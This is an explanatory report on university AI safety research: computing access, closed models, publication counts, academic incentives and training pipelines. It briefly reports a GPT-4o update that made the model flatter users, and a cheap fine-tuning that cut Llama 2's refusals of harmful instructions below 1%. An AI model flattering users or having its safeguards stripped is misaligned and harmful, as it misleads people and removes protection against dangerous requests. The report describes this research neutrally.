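Many professors take company posts partly for the computing power. Participants at a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation reported that AI faculty split their time with industry to use large clusters, unusual data and the newest models (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*). Universities allow this to avoid losing faculty. Whether safety researchers need such posts depends on what they can already use at their universities and which experiments require more.

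### What researchers can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), from Brown University, is the most detailed survey of academics. In April 2024, 50 researchers at 35 institutions described the GPUs they could use for a single project. About 60% were doctoral students. Respondents typically had between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could keep four for weeks. Only 10% could use H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips.

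About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing. A machine with eight A100s, the previous generation of chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Respondents also rated their satisfaction with their GPU access, and 66% gave it 3 or less out of 5. A score of 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted, so the 66% includes people with fairly mild complaints. But one respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and 41% couldn't spread a job across several machines.

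A sample of 50 can support only rough conclusions. Even if Khandelwal and colleagues had chosen people at random, the 85% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and the 66% figure about 13. They instead advertised the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, where people frustrated by a shortage may have been more likely to reply. The survey is reasonable evidence that academics commonly work with a handful of GPUs, but it can't show whether safety groups have more or fewer than other AI groups, and it is too small to compare countries. The differences could be large. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share a new cluster, which turned out to have 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs.

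Larger studies found similar numbers. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) found that 62% of the language researchers surveyed, including some at companies, had fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2% had 1,000 or more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs among accepted papers that gave a number. Most papers didn't give one, so the team also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the survey answer with the published number for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the project had used more GPUs than the paper stated, sometimes for experiments left out of the paper. Published figures therefore often understate what a project needs.

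However, computing may not be the main limit on most researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that more of them named talent than computing as a limit when choosing projects. Academics spent less on computing than company researchers but didn't report using significantly less of it, according to AIhub.

One possible explanation is that researchers choose questions to fit their equipment. Participants in Gil and Jha's workshop thought academics had resigned themselves to whatever work was feasible. A student who never considers an experiment on 500 GPUs won't report rejecting it for lack of computing power. CSET's report is also from 2023, before many researchers had moved to large language models.

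### How long training takes

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would take to train a model from scratch. One example was Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. The Brown team found that four A100s could reproduce it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 41 days using standard settings.

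Some of the savings came from software that makes better use of the chip, and others came from freeing memory. For example, a GPU can discard some intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This adds work, but the freed memory lets the GPU process more text at once, which can save time overall. The best combination of memory-saving methods was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a group that picked its settings carelessly could easily double its training time.

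The table shows the estimated number of days for three sizes of Pythia with the best settings.

| Model | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

Almost no survey respondents could have used four A100s for the 170 days it takes to train the largest model. Even these times are optimistic, because the team timed a few training steps and multiplied, without allowing for crashes or failed attempts. An experiment also usually needs at least two runs, to compare a new training method with the old one. Two runs of the largest model would take 154 days on eight A100s. Newer models are also trained on more text. OLMo-1B is about the same size as Pythia-1B but was trained on ten times as much.

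Frontier training runs are thousands of times larger than that of Pythia-6.9B, which took about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, about 2,900 times as many. At the speed in the table, four A100s would need more than 1,300 years to train the Llama model, even if it fitted in their memory. Leading companies seldom publish the figure for their newest models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate it grows 28-fold in two years.

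### Which safety experiments are out of reach

Safety research varies enormously in how much computing it needs, as the examples in this table show.

| Kind of research | Main requirement | University example | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Skilled people and time | The off-switch game at Berkeley | Yes |
| Running a model through its paid interface | Money for each query | Princeton's tests of AI agents | Usually, though a large study can cost tens of thousands of dollars |
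| Studying an open-weight model | Enough GPU memory to hold it | Causal tracing at MIT and Northeastern | Yes for small models, through a shared service for the largest |
| Further training of an open-weight model | Several times as much memory | Training debaters at New York University | Yes for small models, rarely for the largest |
| Training from scratch | Many GPUs for weeks or months | Cambridge's video game agents | Only for small models |

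Training a model takes more hardware than studying it, largely because training needs more memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one A100. Ordinary training also stores the adjustments to every parameter and a record of past adjustments, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total is 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 of the largest A100s.

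Researchers can avoid much of this cost by training only a small set of added parameters. Some important safety experiments are therefore cheap. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes one in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars on further training of Meta's Llama 2 and cut its refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1%.

Most of the experiments that universities can't do are about how training shapes frontier models. For instance, a researcher might want to know whether removing certain text from the training data would make a frontier model less deceptive. The direct test is to train the model twice, with and without the text. A university can do this with a small model, but a small model may not be capable of the deception in question.

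### Computing and scholarly impact

Academics can do influential work with fewer GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in the largest reported setup by the chips' maximum speed. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the total, but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

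Papers that used more computing power ranked slightly higher in citations. After controlling for year, conference, topic and team size, a paper with ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding computing power to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank.

Only 38.5% of the papers in the study gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the main citation analysis used 2,194 of them. The measure also doesn't account for how long the GPUs ran, so eight A100s count the same whether the researchers used them for an hour or for three months. A paper that relied entirely on a company's paid interface might list no GPUs at all, even though it depended on a huge amount of computing in the company's data centres. Chen and colleagues don't claim that computing caused the difference in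 citations.

For safety research, the study's most important limitation is that it covers only work that researchers finished and published. It shows that researchers can find influential questions that suit modest equipment, but not how valuable the experiments they had to give up would have been. A question can also be important for safety without attracting many citations.

### What companies keep closed

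More GPUs wouldn't help a researcher who needs to look inside a closed model. A paid interface lets users send and receive text, but the company doesn't share the model's parameters, internal activity or training data.

An interface can also make behaviour hard to interpret. If a chatbot does not answer a dangerous request, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. A researcher who wants to know whether safety training works needs to tell these apart. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which makes it harder to study whether that reasoning matches what the model does.

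Some of the strongest models aren't available to outsiders. A company may use a new model internally for months or offer it first to selected partners, so academics often study systems that the company has already surpassed. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use, which could widen the gap.

Collaborating with a company can provide better access, including to clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Gil and Jha. But researchers can't always publish or share the results.

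Terms of service are another obstacle because they commonly forbid users to get round a model's safeguards, which the security labs in Zurich and Pittsburgh need to do. Companies can suspend the accounts of researchers who break the terms, and researchers also worry about lawsuits. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT, with Sayash Kapoor, Percy Liang and others, proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, protecting researchers from being sued if they acted in good faith and followed rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour, protecting their accounts from suspension.

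The second promise may matter more from day to day, because a company can suspend an account far more easily than it can sue. It is also harder to design, since a criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies. Companies could make voluntary promises quickly but might withdraw them after an embarrassing result. A law would last longer, but legislators would have to define good-faith research in a way that doesn't protect people who only want a dangerous answer.

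### Clusters, grants and Nvidia's pledge

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives university researchers free use of a computing cluster, which had 256 A100 GPUs in September 2025. The GPUs alone would have cost about $4.9 million at the price that Khandelwal and colleagues give. CAIS lists 16 academics among the experts it supports, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. If they shared the cluster equally, each would have 16 GPUs, four times the usual number. Specialist staff also help people use the cluster. But CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they had a safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, so the cluster did little for professors new to the field.

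Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley could buy its own machines with its $2,587,634 computing grant. At the 2024 price of about $250,000 for a machine with eight H100s, the grant would cover ten machines, or 80 GPUs, before electricity and maintenance. A group that owns its machines doesn't have to compete with people outside the group for them before a conference deadline, but somebody has to maintain them. Gil and Jha found that this work often falls to doctoral students, who lose research time to failed machines and software updates.

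National research computers are much larger and serve many more people. In the United States, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version, according to Allen and Taufer. Britain's Isambard supercomputer at Bristol has 5,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*.

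Applicants for time on national computers usually have to describe their experiments and expected results in advance. This requirement suits weather simulations better than exploratory AI research, where the result of one experiment determines the next. Well-equipped universities also get most of the computing time. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the time on an earlier set of national machines.

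Nvidia's five-year, $250 million pledge of computing to British researchers is by far the largest of these remedies aimed at safety. BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London will get a share, but most will go to other British safety researchers, according to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia's British cloud partners will provide the computing, and the research will use some of Nvidia's security software, so the gift also promotes the company's products.

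The amount of computing that Nvidia's $250 million pledge will provide depends heavily on how Nvidia values that computing. At the 2024 prices in the Brown study, the money would reserve about 3,100 A100s from Amazon for five years, or buy machines containing at least 10,000 of them. Newer chips would change both numbers. When Nvidia announced the pledge in October 2026, it had not yet chosen the cloud companies or agreed commercial terms with them.

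## Publication counts and academic incentives

Universities publish more safety research papers than companies do, even though frontier labs have more computing power and can look inside their own models. However, companies' papers receive far more citations.

### Five companies and six universities

Ilan Strauss and three colleagues made the most detailed comparison, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind (counted with the rest of Google), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington, from January 2020 to March 2025. They built their sample in four steps:

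1. They searched OpenAlex, a public research database, for papers with an author at one of these institutions and a term such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave 9,439 papers.
2. They kept the papers that contained a word linked to safety, such as "bias", "testing" or "alignment". About half did.
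3. A language model read the titles and abstracts of those papers and rejected most of them. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.
4. The language model assigned each paper to one of eight topics.

The researchers give no error rate for these machine judgements, and they name the model inconsistently. Allowing only one topic per paper also hid some work. For instance, several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, were classified under alignment instead of risks after release.

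They then split the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. The table shows the totals after this adjustment.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of all papers | 12% | 17% |
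| Citations to all papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the company papers and received 58% of the company citations, but OpenAI and Anthropic also had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than any of the universities. The companies were cited mainly for work on alignment and on testing models, while universities were far more prominent in ethics and bias.

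### Research on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight sensitive subjects. For each subject, the last column of the table gives the share of papers that the language model had classed as safety research.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
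| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Inaccurate answers and code | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

They put the totals at 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% and 4% of all generative AI papers from each side. Strauss (2025), in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…*, mistakes the company figure for a share of safety papers, saying that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs deal only with concerns that arise before release.

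As a rough correction, if the percentages in the last column apply equally to both sides, about 19% of the universities' safety papers and 12% of the companies' concerned these subjects. Universities still did more, but both sides neglected the subjects less than the lower figures suggest. The search also missed some relevant work. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a study of patients who ask chatbots for advice might not count.

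Companies published nearly as many papers on inaccurate answers as universities did, despite publishing less than half as many overall. Such mistakes annoy customers, so this fits the view that companies study the problems that hurt sales. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, though the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots partly filled that gap later in 2025.

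### What the comparison leaves out

A company that publishes little safety research may be neglecting the subject or keeping its work private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that companies may withhold research because the results might help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to spend time writing a paper. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company wanted to protect its commercial position.

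The six American universities in the sample are also a small part of the academic world. ETO's *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University, counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and finds an American author on only 21% of them. Carnegie Mellon had the most articles, with 646, but Tsinghua University in Beijing came second with 588. The sample omits ETH Zurich, Oxford, Cambridge and Mila, and any theoretical paper that doesn't mention language models or a similar term.

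Citations are a poor measure of a paper's worth, partly because a few famous papers account for so many. Strauss and colleagues' data leave out the citations to OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000, more than all of Anthropic's papers in the sample combined. People may also cite a company's paper because they use its model. Färber and Tampakis (2023) found in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* that company papers also get much more attention online, and this attention may lead more people to cite them.

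Splitting credit among authors is fair, but it hides which papers were written jointly. It also works badly for people with dual appointments. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one employer, favoring the eleven institutions in their sample, so they would have credited a paper by Roger Grosse, who is at both Toronto and Anthropic, to Anthropic alone.

### Joint teams and other reviews

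*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, suggests that universities and companies contribute different things. Papers published by company teams in 2015 were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be among the most-cited 10%. But university teams combined earlier work in more unusual ways, and their median score on this measure of novelty in 2020 was 2.8 times that of company teams.

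Mixed university-company teams were cited most, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for field and team size. Their work was also less novel than that of university teams. A professor who joins a company project may therefore reach more readers without doing more original work.

Estimates of how often academic and industry researchers publish together vary widely. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found such collaboration in 9% of papers at two conferences between 2010 and 2023, usually with an academic as first author. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found it in roughly a quarter of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They point out that this is less than they would expect if authors teamed up at random.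 That is a strict standard, since professors naturally write with their own students.

Delaney and colleagues looked only at companies and used a narrower definition of safety than Strauss and colleagues. They read the titles and abstracts of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these papers, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, and none were about safety among several interacting AI systems. Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to study either subject, and thought both might progress slowly without help from universities, governments or charities.

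*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger set of over 6 million articles and found that leading AI companies published less than leading universities on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and covered fewer topics. This seems to conflict with the higher safety share for companies in the first table, but that share includes a lot of technical work on alignment and testing.

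### Counts up to 2026

Safety has become a much larger part of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 onwards. A language model classified 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research (0.3%), compared with 999 of the 11,979 accepted so far in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

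Among the specialist safety organisations in the analysis, MATS, a fellowship programme outside the universities, led 48 papers, Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. Mila's total is probably too high, because the rules for counting papers favoured organisations that aren't companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers. Only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the analysts could check were linked to any safety organisation or funder on their list. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from people outside the specialist groups, many of them presumably in ordinary university departments.

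Academics haven't filled all the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified, at least at these three conferences. Between 2019 and 2026, the conferences accepted 45 papers on the safety of interacting AI systems but only five on model organisms. Much safety research appears only in preprints, reports or blog posts, so the true numbers are higher.

Topic counts also depend heavily on definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts interpretability and related work at 56% of safety papers in 2020, while the conference analysis found robustness to be the largest topic at the time. Both drew on few papers for the early years.

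### What academic careers reward

Several features of academic careers may shape university research. The evidence for some is thin, and the points about tenure, authorship and deadlines rest on argument rather than measurement.

Peer reviewers tend to ask what is new in a paper. This encourages researchers to invent a new defence against hostile inputs when carefully testing 12 existing ones might be more useful. The novelty of university teams' work in Liang and colleagues' data fits this incentive, although academics may simply enjoy unusual ideas.

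The tenure clock favours short projects. Suppose a three-year project and a one-year project each have an even chance of success. In six years, an assistant professor working on one project at a time could attempt two long ones, with a 25% chance that both fail, or six short ones, with less than a 2% chance that all fail. Professors can reduce this risk by running several projects at once. Doctoral students are less able to do this, and also need results within a few years.

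First authorship matters because readers usually assume that the first author did most of the work. If six students write one important paper together, only one of them can be first author, unless they list several people as equal contributors. Six smaller papers would give each student a turn. But this incentive to write smaller papers hasn't prevented large collaborations, since the average number of authors on university AI papers has grown steadily, according to Liang and colleagues.

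Conference deadlines fit badly with the release of new models. A student who tests a model in the spring may submit the paper in the autumn and present it the following year, after the company has replaced the model. Preprints solve part of this problem, and academics use them heavily. Maganur and Kejriwal collected 12,520 AI preprints from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025. But a student looking for a job may still need an accepted paper, and a rejection can delay that by months.

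Researchers get little credit for replication and software relative to the work involved, so university groups have relied on outside engineers for some of that work. But some software projects do bring recognition, as AgentDojo did for its builders in Zurich.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on replication. It examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, checking whether they documented what other researchers would need to repeat the work. Papers with company authors used to do this less well than purely academic ones but now do it better, so academic work is not always easier to check. One possible explanation for the change is that companies publish a smaller share of papers than they did around 2020 and choose them more carefully.

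Researchers can still do important work under these incentives. Stanford's direct preference optimisation was new, needed little compute and was quick to test, so it suited an academic career as well as the field. Delaney and colleagues make a similar case for interpretability, which doesn't need the largest models and lends itself to papers. The incentives do more harm when a problem needs years of work by a large team, or when the most useful result would be to confirm an earlier finding.

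### Where universities may have an advantage

Academics have less to lose than a company's staff by publishing findings that would embarrass the company. Strauss recalls that Facebook withheld its own research on how its algorithms harmed users. The Stanford transparency researchers, by contrast, gave OpenAI a low score even though it had supported their centre. But academics lose some of this freedom when they depend on a company's data, as when Meta had to approve their experiments. Companies also publish some bad news about themselves. After an update in 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific tests to track this behaviour in use. Independent nonprofits can be just as frank, though their staff don't have tenure to protect them if a donor objects.

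A professor with tenure can spend decades on a question that has no immediate use. Berkeley's researchers were still extending the off-switch game eight years after they introduced it. But *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical subject it covers, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Applying those shares to the totals in the separate conference analysis would give about five papers in 2020 and four in 2025, so the share may have fallen mostly because the rest of the field grew. Nonprofits can also take on long projects, as LawZero does with its Scientist AI.

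A university already employs lawyers, doctors, philosophers and political scientists, so a safety researcher can work with them without hiring them. Oxford's study of how to verify AI treaties benefited from this range of expertise. But having experts nearby doesn't guarantee that they will work together. Four of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample have law schools, yet the search found only three university papers on copyright, though it may have missed some work by legal scholars. Frontier labs now hire from these fields too, and Google DeepMind has published research on the social setting in which people use AI.

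For research on people, universities have ethics boards, experience of running experiments and students who will take part, as they did in New York University's debate experiments. Many other studies recruit paid volunteers online, which any competent organisation can do. Companies can study far more people by showing different versions of a product to millions of users, but they may measure the wrong thing. The GPT-4o update that users later complained about had done well in OpenAI's tests of this kind. Academics are better placed to study whether a popular product is good for people, if they can get the data.

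Only universities award doctorates, and doctoral students learn by doing research under supervision for several years. This is probably universities' most secure advantage, but other organisations now train researchers too. Anthropic runs a fellowship programme, and MATS led more of the conference safety papers than any other organisation on the analysts' list. However, the two kinds of training overlap. The analysts credited a paper to a fellowship even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements, so some of those papers may owe as much to a university supervisor.

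## Career records of doctoral students, student groups and training programmes

Short fellowships and student-run groups now teach some of the skills taught in a doctorate in weeks or months, and their participants often want the same jobs as doctoral students. Career records show where people went after each kind of training, but not where they would have gone without it.

### How a doctoral student learns safety research

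A student's choice of adviser largely determines what they work on at first. Some students have more than one adviser, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had three at Berkeley: Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Others try out a group before committing to a doctorate. Of the 11 doctoral students in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), three had already worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). One of the three was Lauro Langosco, who led the study of agents that ran past the coin.

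First projects usually extend someone else's work. As a Berkeley undergraduate, Steven Wang worked with Dragan and a doctoral student, Jaime Fisac, on predicting people's behaviour. He then interned at CHAI, where he worked with Hadfield-Menell to extend an existing method for inferring what a robot's designers want. This way, beginners can learn to run and check experiments before they have to think of a good research question.

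Fisac and Hadfield-Menell later returned to the cooperative game between a person and a robot with Vael Gates, a doctoral student in cognitive science. They used models of human thinking from cognitive science to design robots that appeared to be better collaborators, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Students can also switch to AI safety partway through a doctorate. Rohin Shah began his doctorate working on program synthesis, in which software writes other software. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important.

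Many students intern at a company for a summer or longer. Jakob Foerster, who now leads the British lab BOLD, interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind during his Oxford doctorate. An internship gives the student access to more computing power and the company time to assess a possible employee. In computer science, a thesis commonly combines several papers the student has already written, so employers can judge applicants on their papers and their advisers' references before the thesis is finished.

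In 2024, 2,256 people with new computing doctorates from American universities reported their plans. Of these, 56.5% had a definite job, 19.6% had a postdoc and 22.0% were still looking, according to *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science. Its figures imply that only about one in ten had secured a tenure-track professorship.

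### Where CHAI's doctoral students went

CHAI's website lists 15 former doctoral students. Three are professors: Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Fisac at Princeton. Five work at nonprofits, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI. Six are company employees, including Shah at Google DeepMind and Sam Toyer at OpenAI. The other, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, heads a company, Hortus AI.

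The table compares them with the new American computing doctorates who had definite jobs in 2024.

| Employer | CHAI's former doctoral students | New US computing doctorates with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 7 of 15 (47%) | 63.0% |
| University | 3 of 15 (20%) | 30.3% |
| Nonprofit | 5 of 15 (33%) | 3.1% |
| Government | 0 of 15 | 2.4% |

Five of the 15 work at nonprofits, a share that stands out even in such a small group. If each person had a 3.1% chance of working at one, the probability of five or more doing so would be less than 1 in 10,000. All five work on AI safety or on training people for it. Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Toyer also have jobs that clearly concern safety, which brings the total to at least eight of the 15.

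The comparison is rough because NCSES records plans at graduation and CHAI lists later jobs. Gates, for example, planned a postdoc at Stanford before joining FAR.AI. Parts of CHAI's page are years out of date. It still describes Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan as doctoral students, so it is unclear whether they finished their degrees. The list may omit other former students. It also has no comparison group, and Berkeley admits very strong applicants, many of whom would have found good jobs after a doctorate on any subject.

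Counting only doctoral students also leaves out some of CHAI's academic influence. Two of its former postdocs, Karthika Mohan and Erdem Biyik, became professors as well. Sadigh, a former Berkeley student, advised Biyik at Stanford. A graduate who becomes a professor can train many others, so even three professors may have a considerable effect on the field.

### Company jobs and pay

Companies hire most new AI PhD graduates, but the share hired by universities has recently grown. In the United States and Canada, the share going into industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number going to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145. Some of the university jobs were probably postdocs, so many of these people may still move to companies.

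For people who received computing doctorates in 2024, the median expected salary was $180,000 in industry, $100,000 in academia and $70,000 in a postdoc, according to NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*. NCSES counts nonprofits and government as industry here, so these figures probably understate the pay gap between universities and companies.

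Professors earn more than the academic median suggests. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives a median nine-month salary of $128,000 for newly hired American assistant professors in 2025. Professors can often pay themselves from grants in the summer, and three more months at the same rate would bring the total to about $171,000. The largest loss of income comes earlier, since someone who spent two years as a postdoc at $70,000 a year would earn $220,000 less over that time than in the median industry job.

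At 63 departments that CRA has followed since 2020, the number of computer science doctorates awarded each year rose by 50.6% in five years, to a record 1,351 in 2025. But departments admitted fewer new doctoral students that year, and CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* predicts fewer graduates in the early 2030s as a result.

### Fellowships and mentoring programmes

A doctoral fellowship pays some or all of a student's costs, which makes the student less dependent on the adviser's grants. Open Philanthropy chose 33 doctoral students for its AI fellowship from 2019 to 2022 and committed about $7.5 million to them. Fellows could decide which research was most valuable. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost for five of the 11 students in the 2022 class.

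At least two students from Open Philanthropy's 2022 class now lead university or institute groups: Maksym Andriushchenko in Tübingen and Zhijing Jin in Toronto. Gleave was also in that class. But Open Philanthropy chose students partly for their academic excellence, so several would probably have had successful careers without its funding.

Mentoring programmes are much shorter. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher, often from a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit, for about three months. In summer 2026 it offered housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget and a research manager to help keep the project on track. The table compares MATS with the programmes run by Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy.

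| Programme | Size | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 446 people in four years | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% co-founded a safety startup |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 200 people since early 2025 | Over 65% published work from the fellowship |
| GovAI fellowships | 74 people in 2025 | Alumni went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute |
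| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | – | Pilot runs from September 2026 to February 2027 |

These results measure different things and all come from the organisations themselves. MATS's 80% covers only people who finished before 2025, according to another MATS announcement, so it is less up to date than it looks.

MATS held its first autumn programme in 2026 and now plans three programmes a year. If each took about 120 people, as the summer one did, MATS would train about 360 people a year. For comparison, 442 people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry, academia or government in the United States and Canada in 2024.

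Such programmes partly compete with the doctorate. Longterm Wiki reports that in one survey of MATS alumni, only 20% of respondents had a doctorate, while 40% had a master's degree and 40% a bachelor's. People can also do both. Glenn Matlin joined MATS while he was a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, which reports that the programme connected him with more research funding.

### Whether a doctorate is worth the time

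A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 and takes five years, as is typical at CHAI, will finish in 2032. By then, AI could have changed so much that the student's subject is obsolete or AI does much of the research the student trained to do. Many people who expect this would rather start work at once. Chan went to work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while he was still enrolled at Berkeley. An organiser at the University of Chicago says that three students there left college because they thought they had little time to make a difference.

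Doctoral students do research while they train for it. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student when he and his colleagues published "The Off-Switch Game". A doctorate also gives people time to change direction, as Shah did, and practice in finding their own questions. Anyone who wants to become a professor normally needs one.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a graduate could do 60 units of useful research a year in a job now, or 100 units a year after a five-year doctorate. If they did no useful research as a student, their total output would take 12.5 years from the start of the doctorate to match what they would have done in the job. If they did 40 units a year as a student, it would take 7.5 years. People also learn in jobs, which would lengthen both periods.

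Whether to pursue a doctorate depends on how long human researchers will be needed and how much the student can achieve before graduating. A doctorate makes most sense for someone who wants to teach or has found an adviser working on an urgent problem, and less sense for someone who already has a good job offer in safety research and needs no further training for it.

### A student-run group at Georgia Tech

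Students can start learning about AI safety well before choosing between a job and a doctorate. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative is one of many student-run groups, with a few professors as advisers. Gaurav Sett founded it in 2022. Open Philanthropy has supported it, and the university now lets it use a conference room for free.

Its main activity is a six-week introductory course, which it calls a fellowship although participants aren't employees. They meet weekly in small groups to discuss readings. The group runs a technical course and a policy course, both open to people outside the university.

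| Course | Term | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Autumn 2025 | 150 | 58 (39%) |
| Technical | Spring 2026 | 88 | 68 (77%) |
| Policy | Autumn 2025 | 94 | 22 (23%) |
| Policy | Spring 2026 | 27 | 21 (78%) |

About 85% of participants in the policy course were still attending at the end, compared with 50% in the technical course. Those rates imply that about 100 of the 169 people accepted finished their course. Many participants didn't do the readings, so the organisers are considering longer meetings with time to read.

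*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, reports that more than 15 of the group's members found AI safety roles during the year. Khire and colleagues call the year an outlier, so it is a poor guide to what other groups can expect. The total includes temporary fellowships as well as permanent jobs. Dividing 15 by the 169 people accepted would give a misleading placement rate, because some of those who found roles were organisers or had joined in earlier years.

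The organisers put most of their effort into a few promising members. They look for reliability, impressive work in another field and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes. They then recommend them for research projects, send them to workshops and encourage them to help run the group. The group's leaders hold about four individual meetings a week with newcomers. One of these meetings, a dinner, led Parv Mahajan to become an organiser. He later completed a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR.

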